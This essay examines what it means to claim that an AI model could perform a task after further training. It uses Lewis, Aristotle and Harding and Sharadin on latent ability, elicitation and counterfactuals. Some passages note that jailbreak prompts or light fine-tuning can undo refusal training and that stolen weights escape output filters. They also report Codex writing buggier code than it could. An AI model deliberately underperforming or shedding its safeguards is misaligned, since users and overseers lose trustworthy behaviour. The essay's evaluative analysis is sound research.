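# What it means to say an AI model could do a task if it were trained further

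## Three meanings of "the model could do it"

People who test AI models often conclude that a model could perform some task if someone trained it a little further. The task might be answering letters in a new language or planning an attack on a computer network. Such a conclusion goes beyond the test scores because it concerns what would happen after a change that perhaps nobody has made. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about claims of this form, mostly claims about people, and their distinctions are useful for AI models too.

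In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1976) observed that an ape can't speak Finnish but he can, because nothing about his larynx or nervous system rules it out. Yet he also can't speak Finnish, and nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he has never learned the language. Lewis saw no contradiction here. To say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines, often imprecisely, which facts those are. Lewis's speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his anatomy, but not with those facts plus his lack of training. A speaker may use either set of facts, as long as they don't switch between them during an argument.

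Using a different word doesn't help. Lewis remarks that "ability", "capacity", "power" and "potentiality" all shift in meaning in the same way, and so does "capability", the word AI researchers favour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This definition is sensible, but anyone who uses it still has to specify the conditions.

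Saying that a model "could do it" can mean three things. The first is that the model can do the task now, meaning that it reliably succeeds when asked in the ordinary way. The second is that the model has the ability but something keeps it from showing, just as a Finnish speaker with laryngitis still knows Finnish. Researchers call this a latent capability. The third is that the model lacks the ability but could acquire it through training, just as Lewis didn't speak Finnish but could have learned it.

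Lewis's account needs some repair. Garrett objects that if "compatible" means logically compatible, the Finnish example fails, because there is no logical contradiction in a man or an ape speaking Finnish without having learned it (Garrett and Joaquin 2026, *Introduction to the Special Issue*, *Organon F*). Compatibility with an irrelevant fact, such as who is president, doesn't give anyone an ability either. The objection matters for models because it is logically possible for a language model to produce a perfect page of Finnish by luck, and nobody would call that an ability. People want to know what the model's present make-up would cause it to do.

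Lewis later tried a different account, in notes published after his death. As Garrett reports it, a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle, and an obstacle is anything that would cause failure and would still be there if things were a little different. On this view, a badly worded question is not much of an obstacle, since a slight rewording removes it, but not having taken years of Finnish lessons plausibly is one. Whether someone is able to do something then depends on how big a change counts as "a little", and people who argue about what a little further training would do to a model are arguing about much the same thing.

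### Learning grammar and using it

Aristotle drew a closely related distinction more than two thousand years earlier in *On the Soul*. He says we can call a man "a knower" in three senses. In the first, he is a knower because human beings can acquire knowledge. In the second, he has learned grammar and can use it whenever he likes, if nothing external prevents him. In the third and fullest sense, he is recognising a particular letter A at this moment. Aristotle also notes that "he may become a general" means something different when said of a boy than when said of a grown man. According to *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, Aristotle's early work had already separated possessing knowledge from using it, and *On the Soul* added the potentiality to acquire it.

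Aristotle's distinctions match the three claims about models closely but not exactly. The man who has learned grammar but isn't using it corresponds to two of them. If nothing prevents him from using it, he can do the task now, and if something does, his ability is latent. The person who has yet to learn corresponds to the model that could acquire the ability. Aristotle adds that whatever leads someone from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". AI researchers call the equivalent step in models elicitation, and they too contrast it with teaching.

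Aristotle had more trouble with learning, and his readers still disagree about what kind of change he thought it was. Bowin (2012), in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, argues that a pupil who starts with no belief rather than a false one does not undergo an ordinary alteration, because the lesson destroys no contrary quality and preserves the capacity it fulfils. Whether or not this reading of Aristotle is right, it bears on training. A successful lesson shows that the pupil already had the potential to learn, but not that the pupil already had the knowledge.

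### How a model comes by its abilities, and how people test for them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Numbers called weights represent those strengths, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers train the model on an enormous body of text for weeks or months, and it learns the patterns in that text. The resulting base model is good at continuing a passage but often poor at following instructions, so developers then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and developers reward the good ones and penalise the bad.

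Other methods do not change the weights. A prompt is the text or image that a user gives the model, and a better prompt can produce a better answer. Tool scaffolding is software that developers build around a model so that it can, for instance, browse the web, run programs or keep notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She keeps her general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve there and then. A model that can write a correct program but has no means of running it is in a somewhat similar position.

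Researchers disagree about whether an ability can be latent if only training brings it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity as it runs) will bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) holds that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning is inherently elicitation or creation, since either may only make more reliable what the model could already produce. The second view seems better. Fine-tuning that only gets a model to put its answers in the right format changes the weights, but it would be odd to say that it taught the model the subject.

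A dangerous capability evaluation systematically tests a model for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The results matter because many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold of ability. It also matters whether an ability is latent or absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power, whereas having to teach the model an ability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

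Some researchers try to avoid the ambiguity by tying capability to the test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes "can do it now" measurable, but a failure then shows only that the system didn't do the task under that protocol. For example, a false-belief test checks whether a model keeps track of what another person wrongly believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a base model may be unable to answer such a test in the required format and still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

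### What would make each claim true

The three claims have different truth conditions, the philosophical term for the circumstances in which a claim is true or false. The claim that a model can do a task now is true if, with its current weights, it reliably succeeds under the conditions the speaker has in mind. The claim that it has a latent ability is true if those weights already contain what the task needs, whatever its scores, and something else causes its failures. The claim that it could acquire the ability is true if a certain course of training would produce it.

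That last condition is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were the case that may not be the case. Claims of latent ability usually bring one in too: take away the obstacle, and the model would succeed. (One old theory defines all abilities this way, as what a person would do if she tried.)

Lewis's paper contains a workable rule for counterfactuals, which is to suppose that something had gone differently and hold everything else as close to fixed as consistency allows. Holding every other fact fixed would create a contradiction, since those facts include the way things actually went. If someone had fine-tuned a particular model on Finnish letters, for example, its later weights and scores must differ, but its pretraining, size and starting weights should stay as they were. An evaluator who also imagines a better pretraining run is talking about another model. The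 speaker has to choose and state how much training the supposition may include.

### The same scores, two verdicts

Imagine two evaluators who give a base model 200 short letters in Finnish and ask for replies in Finnish. Eight of the replies are acceptable. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on 400 other letters paired with good replies, and the copy writes acceptable replies to 170 out of 200 new letters. Both evaluators accept these results, but one reports that the original model could answer Finnish letters and the other reports that it could not.

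They may not disagree. She is right if she means that the model could acquire the ability, as the copy showed. If he means that the model could do the job as it stood, he is also right, given the result of eight out of 200. More testing wouldn't help, because they only need to say what they each mean by "could".

Suppose she means something stronger, that the Finnish was already in the model and the 400 letters only drew it out. He thinks the letters taught it. This is a real dispute, but the scores can't settle it. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same result before any training, and that accuracy can rise with more data whether the training elicits the ability or teaches it. The evaluators would need other evidence, such as how much Finnish the pretraining text contained, or how well the base model does when it only has to choose between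 answers instead of composing a letter.

Existing Finnish models give some idea of what such evidence might show. The developers of Poro 34B pretrained it on Finnish as well as English. In *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024), the base model scores about 76 on a Finnish test of general knowledge, against 49 for Llama 33B and 23 for Falcon-40b, two models of similar size. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) reports that when another project later fine-tuned Poro 34B to follow instructions, cutting the Finnish part of the training data to a tenth, around 400 samples, still gave competitive results. It is more plausible that those samples helped a model that already knew Finnish behave like an assistant in it than that they taught it the language.

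The developers of Poro 2 instead took Llama 3.1, a family of existing models, and pretrained it further. *Continued Pretraining*, a guide from the chip maker AMD, reports that the resulting models are substantially better at Finnish than Llama's own instruction-following versions. For the smaller Poro 2 model, this training used 165 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Finnish, English, computer code and mathematics, according to the model card for *Llama Poro 2 8B Instruct*. "Could acquire it" is the natural description of the Llama model before this training. The description doesn't fit perfectly, though, because the training did not start from nothing. AMD also says that strong English can carry over and help with the new language.

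The inference is harder between these two cases, and researchers sometimes make it too quickly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on just 1,000 examples, after which its reasoning performance matched that of OpenAI's o1-preview. It argues that the most natural explanation is that the pretrained weights already contained the ability to reason, and it concludes that no amount of later training can elicit what pretraining never supplied. If "elicit" means bringing out what is already there, the conclusion is true by definition and puts no limit on what later training might teach. The explanation of the 1,000-example result is a substantive claim, and it may well be right. But a small number of examples can still carry a lot of information, and the fine-tuning could have succeeded whether the model started with the whole skill, most of its ingredients, or only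 an unusual readiness to learn it.

Someone who says a model could do a task may mean that it can do the task now, that it has the ability but something is hiding it, or that it could acquire the ability. The listener needs to ask which of these the speaker means and, if a training run has succeeded, what that success shows about the model before the run.

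## What it is for a model to have a capability now

To tell whether training brought out an ability or taught it, an evaluator needs some idea of what it would have meant for the model to have the ability beforehand, which a test score doesn't provide. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that treating a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what capability is, usually an unstated one. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin set out such a theory in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They propose, roughly, that having a capability means that the model would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Most of their effort goes into explaining what "reliably" and "tried" could mean for a language model.

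Harding and Sharadin define a model as only the mathematical function set by the weights and the network's design, which takes in a list of tokens and gives every possible next token a score. They call everything else background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the software that cuts text into tokens, and the rule for choosing a token from the scores. This boundary makes sense because evaluators routinely vary these conditions while keeping the weights fixed, though they admit that the choice is largely a convention. Under this definition, fine-tuning produces a different model. A task needs a supply of individual instances, or queries, and a standard of success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is giving their sum.

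### Three requirements

Reliability is one of three requirements that Harding and Sharadin set for any account of capability. They imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random from the whole vocabulary. UNIFORM might produce any reply that a language model has written, yet it can do hardly anything in the sense evaluators care about. An ability therefore requires success across a range of queries, and a single impressive transcript is weak evidence of one. How much reliability is enough depends on the task. A model that produces hate speech in even one situation may already be a concern.

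"Reliable" can mean strong or robust, in the terms Kasirzadeh and McGeer use in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. Strength is how likely the behaviour is under the right conditions, and robustness is how wide the range of those conditions is. A dog that always sits for its owner but ignores everybody else has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit on command.

The next requirement is to separate competence from performance, a distinction that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Suppose that Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong if he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a clumsy prompt can make a model fail at a task it is able to do. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt often raises a model's score, and a "jailbreak" prompt can get a model to answer requests that it normally refuses, though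 neither changes the weights. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with two students, one who knows the material but fails from anxiety and one who passes by cheating, and criticizes researchers who study language models for almost always looking for cases like the second. Comparisons with people can also be unfair because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

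The cheating student illustrates the last requirement, that success by coincidence shouldn't count. Kevin might sort a whole collection correctly because he has memorised those particular vases and their labels, or because he is separating battered vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. For models, Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

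Real evaluations have had the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises. It often followed simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers tested it on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on that set was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

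### From "there are conditions" to "if it tries"

Harding and Sharadin think that most AI researchers use what they call the orthodox analysis, on which a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the queries. This analysis is related to Lewis's compatibility account of "can". In *Agentive Modals* (2016), Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan object to Lewis's account with the case of Susie, a small child who begs to take her parent's turn at darts. Nothing about Susie or the room rules out a bullseye, but it isn't clearly true that she can hit one. The orthodox analysis handles Susie's case by requiring reliable success, and the case of Kevin in the dark by requiring that success only in some set of background conditions.

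Coincidental success is still a problem, because Harding and Sharadin count any procedure for turning a query into an input as a prompting strategy. A strategy could therefore add 23 and 34 itself and tell the model to output the result. Any model that can copy a number would then count as excellent at addition.

They therefore make the analysis conditional. A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, across the queries, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They say a model is "trying" when its output is best explained this way, but they don't claim that it has a will. An output can count as an attempt and still be wrong.

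The share of outputs that are attempts is *t*, and the share of attempts that succeed is *s*. If every success comes from an attempt, the ordinary score is *t* × *s*. Capability depends on this product under the orthodox analysis, and on *s* alone under the conditional analysis.

The base model that wrote acceptable replies to eight of 200 Finnish letters could have got that result in two ways. If it attempted only ten replies and carried on writing the sender's letter in the other 190 cases, as base models tend to do, then *t* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.8. If it attempted all 200 replies, mostly in terrible Finnish, then *t* is 1 and *s* is 0.04. The score is 4 per cent either way, but the model has a much better claim to be able to answer Finnish letters in the first case, even though ten attempts is a small sample.

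Harding and Sharadin use the same separation to interpret common prompting and training methods. Putting worked examples in a prompt partly serves to get the model to try the intended task, so it raises *t*. Asking the model to reason step by step raises *s*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the outputs that people prefer, mostly lowers *t* for harmful tasks and leaves *s* unchanged. They make this last claim because the method changes the weights relatively little and penalises large departures from the model's earlier outputs, and because jailbreak prompts or a small amount of further training can bypass it. These reasons are good but empirical, and they could fail to hold for a particular model or a heavier training method.

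### Testing whether a model is trying

All this depends on being able to recognise an attempt. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter.

If a user asks only for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57, the evaluator can replace 23 with 24 and see whether the answer changes. She can also ask for "the sum of" the two numbers and see whether the answer remains 57. A model that is adding should pass both checks. A model instructed to output 57 would fail the first, because it would still answer 57. Harding and Sharadin also consider a model that is instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to produce 57. This model would probably fail the second kind of check, giving a different number when the plus sign is replaced with the word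 "plus". If the evaluator suspects that the model is copying its answer from an instruction, she can test this directly by changing the 57 in the instruction and seeing whether the output changes to match.

In the evaluation procedure built on this test, the evaluator generates many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. She then uses a criterion chosen in advance to discard every output that isn't an attempt at the task, which Harding and Sharadin call rejection sampling. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions. Evaluators can therefore give each model the prompts that suit it best. Harding and Sharadin think this is fairer than using one prompt for all models, because the same prompt may handicap some models more than others. Prompts that dictate the answer don't distort the result, because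 the evaluator discards the outputs they produce.

Discarding data can make a model look more capable than it is. A model that attempts only three of 200 queries and gets all three right has a perfect record, but Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from such a narrow range. The rejection step can also remove genuine failures. If a model that adds badly answers 60 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34, it hasn't responded to the change in the numbers. By the behavioural test it wasn't adding, so its wrong answers aren't counted.

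Harding and Sharadin admit several other limits of their test. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. Real understanding of language and a very good grasp of which words tend to occur together may be two such abilities. For some tasks there are no irrelevant changes to make. In translation, almost any change to the source text calls for a change in the result, and replying to letters is nearly as difficult to test. It can also be hard to tell how much a question must be reworded to take it far enough from text the model has memorised. Any body of behaviour also has more than one possible explanation. They therefore treat the test as one way of applying their definition and expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model.

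### Ability in general and ability in a particular setting

So far the account concerns general ability (Harding and Sharadin call it generic), which a tennis player without a racquet still has. People often care more about specific ability, which for a model means what it can do in the setting where people will use it. To assess that, Harding and Sharadin would hold fixed whatever is fixed in that setting. For example, users of a chat website can change the prompt but not the rule for sampling tokens.

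Either can exist without the other. Kevin might earn a good living working for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has memorised, even though he couldn't judge a new one. A model that has memorised every question it will face is in the same position. Conversely, suppose a company puts a perfect filter between a model and its users, so that no harmful output gets through. The filtered system can't produce harmful text, but the model inside it still can. (Such a filter is an example of what philosophers call a mask.) The company may reasonably care about the whole system, but anyone worried about theft of the weights should care about the model, because the thief won't install the filter.

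A generic ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense need not be robust, since a model needs only one suitable set of background conditions to have it. This is the right standard for assessing misuse, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. But a hospital can learn very little from it about whether the model will handle the questions its doctors happen to type.

### The golfer and the red sweets

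The "if she tried" theory of ability goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and G. E. Moore took it up in the early twentieth century. It is appealing because it distinguishes Susie from an expert, but philosophers have raised counterexamples to it for decades.

J. L. Austin gave a famous counterexample about golf. A skilled player tries an easy shot and misses, so it is false that he would have succeeded if he had tried, yet he surely was able to make it. Harding and Sharadin's version avoids this difficulty because it requires reliable success over many queries, which allows for a single failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar recent theory by Romy Jaster, on which a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

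Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is more troublesome. He imagines being offered a bowl of red sweets when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional "if he chose to take one, he would" is true. But he can't bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one, no matter how reliably he would do so once he had chosen.

### A model that never tries

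A language model could be in the position Lehrer describes. Harding and Sharadin imagine that reinforcement learning from human feedback works perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets a model to attempt hate speech. They think people would then say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that if the model tried to produce hate speech, it would succeed. They aren't sure that this conditional is definitely true or false, given how little they mean by "trying". The evaluation procedure can't settle the question, because the evaluator would discard every output and have nothing to score. She also can't treat the conditional the way introductory logic courses teach it, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, because a model that never tried anything would then count as able to do everything.

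Harding and Sharadin suggest repairing the analysis with an account from Mandelkern and colleagues, on which someone can do a thing if there is some practically available action such that, if she tried to do that action, she would do the thing. The action she tries needn't be the thing itself. Austin's golfer could have made the shot because he could have aimed to the right of a certain tree, and if he had tried to, the ball would have gone in the right direction. Lehrer can't take a sweet because taking one isn't practically available to a man with his phobia.

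How well the repair works depends on what it means for an action to be practically available. Mandelkern and colleagues say that an action is typically available if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal (or avoiding it), which requires knowing that it is such a way. In their example, Lizzie faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, but since she doesn't know which one wins, it isn't clearly true that she can win. A bystander who knows the answer may still say that she can, since she only has to press button seven. Mandelkern and colleagues accept both ways of speaking. They also concede that what a person could reasonably decide on may itself depend on her abilities, and say they want to clarify the idea of ability, not reduce it to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia is right that this leaves the theory incomplete, because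 the theory doesn't explain why taking a sweet is available to most people and not to Lehrer.

Harding and Sharadin make a more concrete proposal for language models, on which an action is available to a model in a given setting to the degree that it is probable. The action's probability is the total probability of all the outputs that would count as doing it. Evaluators can estimate this by sampling, which avoids the circularity. On this view, if a model has practically no chance of producing hate speech under any prompt, hate speech isn't available to it, and it lacks the ability to produce it.

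This repair gives the answer Harding and Sharadin wanted, but it needs a threshold below which a chance counts as none, and they don't name one. Without a threshold, no string would be ruled out under the usual sampling methods that don't cut off unlikely tokens, because these give every string a probability above zero. The repair also makes *t* matter again, after the conditional analysis had set it aside. A model whose chance of trying is negligible under every prompt now counts as unable, however skilled it would be if it tried.

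The repaired analysis seems acceptable as an account of what a model can do now, but not as an account of latent ability. Two models might refuse every request for hate speech, the first because training has destroyed whatever it needs to write any, and the second because training has only made it refuse. On the repaired analysis neither model has the ability, but the second would be as capable as before if somebody removed its tendency to refuse.

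### Ability without trying

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave trying out of the account of ability. The philosopher Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, points out that people say that steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, or that a type of coal is able to burn without smoke, without supposing that either one tries. He proposes that "S is able to do A" is true if S does A in some possibility that the circumstances leave open. The sentence also presupposes that, in every such possibility where S does A, some state of S is causally sufficient for A, given suitable background conditions.

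He illustrates causal sufficiency with a model of an expert darts player, Ava. The variables *I*, *M*, *C* and *T* are each 1 or 0, depending on whether she intends to throw, makes the correct movement, has favourable conditions (no sudden gust of wind, nobody pushing her) and hits the target. For an expert, *M* = *I* and *T* = min(*C*, *M*), so when conditions are favourable, her intention determines whether she hits the target. This isn't true of a beginner, because his movement also depends on chance. The same idea explains why it sounds odd to say that someone who has bought a lottery ticket is able to win, and just as odd to say that she is unable to.

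Santorio doesn't discuss language models, but it is fairly clear how his account would apply. If the relevant state is the model's weights and the prompt is part of the background, then UNIFORM is able to do very little, because its output depends on chance. The model that never attempts hate speech is unable to produce it, and the account needs no repair to get this result. Coincidence is harder to exclude. When a prompt dictates the answer 57, the weights and the prompt together are enough for a correct answer. To avoid crediting the model with addition, one would have to restrict which prompts belong to the background or require that the model really be adding. To answer this same question, Harding and Sharadin introduced the notion of trying.

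*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses Harding and Sharadin's "if it tried" definition, and *Just aware enough* (2026) draws on their three requirements in discussing how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) connects their account to a tradition of measurement that treats a capability as a hidden factor, which evaluators have to infer from performance on many tasks.

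*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) develops that tradition without any notion of trying. It treats a capability as a property that comes in degrees, whose level, together with the difficulty of a task, predicts how likely the system is to succeed. More capability always helps, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. This suggests also checking which letters the base model's eight good Finnish replies answered. If they were mostly the easiest letters, the model's limited skill is a natural explanation of the other 192 replies. If the good replies are spread evenly over easy and hard letters, something other than skill probably determined which ones succeeded.

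## Which training the claim supposes, and of which model

Testing a model's present behaviour, however carefully, can't settle what the model could do after further training, because that depends on weights it doesn't have yet. It also depends on which training the speaker has in mind, and "if someone trained it further" doesn't specify who does the training, on what data, by what method or for how long. The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals makes it fairly clear how much is missing.

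### The closest worlds

The account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the closest world where its first half holds, meaning the one that differs least from ours. Lewis objected in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973) that several worlds may tie for closest. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French may be just as close to ours as a world where both are Italian.

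Lewis therefore required the second half to hold in every closest world. On his account it is true that the two men would have been both French or both Italian, but false that they would have been French and false that they would have been Italian. They might have been French, though, because "might" requires the second half to hold in only one of the closest worlds. In *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis says that he, Stalnaker and John Pollock all accept the "every closest world" condition, at least when there are finitely many cases to consider. The paper mostly leaves aside the separate question of how practice and context determine which worlds are closest.

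If the closest world were simply the one that differs least from ours, then the closest world in which someone trains a model further would be one in which they adjust its weights once, on a single example. One adjustment changes very little, so "If someone trained this model further, it would write good Finnish letters" would be false of nearly every model that can't write them already. But nobody who makes such a claim has so little training in mind.

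Lewis later gave a more detailed proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals. The closest worlds match ours exactly for as long as possible, depart from it by a small miracle, and then develop according to the laws of nature. It matters little or not at all whether later events resemble ours. Lewis was answering an objection from Kit Fine. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where the button malfunctions looks far more like ours afterwards than a world in ruins does, so a simple test of overall similarity makes the sentence false. The same mistake is possible with training, because a failed run leaves the world looking much as it does now. That similarity is no reason to think a run would fail.

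On this proposal, the closest world in which a model gets more training matches ours until shortly before the training begins, and from then on people act according to their plans and resources. If the developer was about to give the model a routine update on English customer-service conversations, the closest world is probably the one with that update. An evaluator who worries that a thief will train the model on virology papers is thinking of a different world, which may be much further from ours.

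Adding detail to the first half of a counterfactual can change whether it is true. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it wouldn't have. In the same way, a developer may be right that its model would stay harmless if trained further, and an evaluator may be right that the model would become dangerous if trained further on a particular set of papers. The developer's statement therefore doesn't refute the evaluator's.

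### Would, might, and some permitted run

"It would succeed" requires success in every closest world, and "it might succeed" requires success in at least one. On another reading, which doesn't depend on closeness, the claim is that at least one of the training runs the speaker allows would work, even if nobody is likely to carry it out. People who ask what a determined attacker could do with a model usually mean this, because the attacker chooses the run. This reading resembles Lewis's account of "can" more than his account of "would", with a training budget as the facts the speaker holds fixed.

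The claim can be written as a schema:

> There are data *D* and a method *A*, within budget *B*, such that training *M* on *D* with *A* produces a model that scores at least *t* on task *T* with probability at least *p*.

*M* is the model before the further training. The budget *B* covers data, methods, computing power and expertise. The threshold *t* is now a score, whereas earlier it was a share of attempts. The training data must not include the test questions, since the model could then memorise the answers.

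The claim includes a probability *p* because training involves chance. For instance, developers usually shuffle the examples, so two runs with the same data and method end with somewhat different weights. People sometimes hold the result of a chance event fixed in a counterfactual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone declines to bet on a coin, it lands heads, and a friend says, "if you had bet heads you would have won". But nobody has drawn the random numbers for a training run that never took place, so there is no result to hold fixed, and the speaker has to say how likely success must be.

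The schema is still counterfactual, since perhaps nobody has trained *M* on *D*. But once the data and method are fully specified, a claim's truth depends much less on which possible situations count as closest to the actual one.

If a larger budget permits every training run that a smaller one does, raising the budget can't make a true claim false. A long run can damage a model, but someone with a large budget is free to stop early. On the "would" reading, a larger budget could make the claim false, because a developer with more money may choose a different run.

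A single pair of data and method is enough to prove the claim, no matter how many other pairs fail. But the pair has to succeed at a rate of at least *p*, and one good run shows only that it sometimes works. Suppose *p* is 0.9. If a pair's true success rate were below that, the chance of 29 successes in 29 runs would be under 5 per cent, so an evaluator who wants this much assurance needs 29 successes in a row. If *p* is 0.5, five in a row are enough.

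An evaluator who tries a hundred training runs without success hasn't refuted the claim, because she has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible runs. Even with the same training method, the number of ways to choose 400 letters from a pool of 10,000 has more than 700 digits. Her failures are still evidence against the claim, and they are stronger evidence if she is skilled, tried very different approaches and never got a score much above zero. But to show that no run within the budget would work, she needs a general argument, such as that the network is too small to store what the task requires.

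There may also be a set of letters that works although nobody knows which it is, just as Lizzie did not know which of the 100 buttons won the prize. If the budget covers only the final run, the claim may be true but useless to an attacker who would need thousands of failed runs to find the right data. If the claim is about what a person could do with the model, the budget should include the search.

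### Why the budget needs a limit

If the budget has no limit, an argument with four premises leads to an absurd-sounding result:

1. A model is able to do a task if some permitted course of training would make it succeed.
2. Every course of training is permitted.
3. Some course of training that starts from random weights would produce a network of a given design that does the task.
4. Any other network of that design with random weights could go through the same course, with much the same result.

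Therefore a network of that design with random weights, which produces gibberish, is already able to do the task.

Premise 3 is true of anything that today's language models can do, since developers ordinarily begin pretraining with random weights. Premise 4 is a modest empirical assumption. Anyone who doubts it can use a cruder version of the argument that needs neither premise. If every method is permitted, we could erase the network's weights and copy in those of a network that can do the task, so it makes no difference what the original network was like.

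Fine-tuning and training from scratch differ only in degree. Harding and Sharadin point out that tuning an existing model is the same kind of process as training a new one whose starting weights happen to be the old model's. Any line between the two has to be a threshold on some quantity, so the distinction alone doesn't settle which training the claim supposes.

The conclusion is true and harmless if it only means that the network could acquire the ability, much as "he may become a general" is true of a boy. It is even somewhat informative about the network's design, since a network with a hundred weights couldn't learn to answer letters however it was trained. But with an unlimited budget, the conclusion is true of untrained models as well as trained ones, so it can't be about what the trained model's weights contain. To make a claim about those weights, one has to limit the budget (premise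 2) or deny that success after training is enough for ability (premise 1).

### A small amount of data, compared with pretraining

A natural way to limit the training budget is to compare the new training with the old. Chen and colleagues did this in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), their paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex. They had to define "could" in order to identify cases in which a model does worse for the user than it could.

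"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" calls a model "capable" of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. Because "capacity" is a near synonym of "capability", the definition gets its content from two conditions, either of which the paper treats as sufficient. The condition that covers further training is that someone can make the model perform the task by finding a better prompt, by altering the network directly ("model surgery"), by fine-tuning it on "a much smaller quantity of data" than pretraining took, or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The paper doesn't say that either condition is necessary, so a model that fails after a small amount of fine-tuning may still be capable. Nor does it present its account of alignment, which uses these conditions, as final.

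Whether the appeal to latent capabilities is circular depends on which techniques the sentence's final clause applies to. If it is a condition on every technique in the list, an evaluator has to know whether a fine-tuning run harnessed an ability or added one before she can apply the test, and that is what she hoped to learn from it. If the clause only describes the techniques the list doesn't name, the test for fine-tuning isn't circular, because she only has to compare two quantities of data. But the test is then very lenient. The 165 billion tokens used to train the smaller Poro 2 model would be less than 2 per cent of the data for a model pretrained on ten trillion tokens, and that much text can teach a model a great deal of Finnish.

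The phrase "some other technique" suggests that Chen and colleagues thought of small fine-tuning runs as one technique for harnessing latent abilities. That is often a reasonable assumption, but it isn't a way to find out what such runs do.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" relies on an assumption about further training to argue that Codex is misaligned. Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained high-quality code, and the gap was wider for larger models. Its performance with the good prompts is evidence that it could write code with fewer bugs. The paper's definition of misalignment also requires that Codex be capable of distinguishing users who want correct code from users who don't. For this, the paper cites an instruction to write correct code and says "we assume the model could easily be fine-tuned" to detect it. The assumption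 is plausible, but it is a counterfactual about training, and half of the argument depends on it.

The second condition is that the model can do another task that it could do only by doing the first. This is difficult to establish from behaviour. A model that correctly answers questions about a Finnish letter may be reading Finnish, or it may recognise a few nouns and guess the rest. To show that it could answer only by reading Finnish, the evaluator would probably have to study the computation inside the network. A model might also carry out a step as part of a larger task even though no one can get it to produce that step as an answer, much as people follow rules of grammar they can't state.

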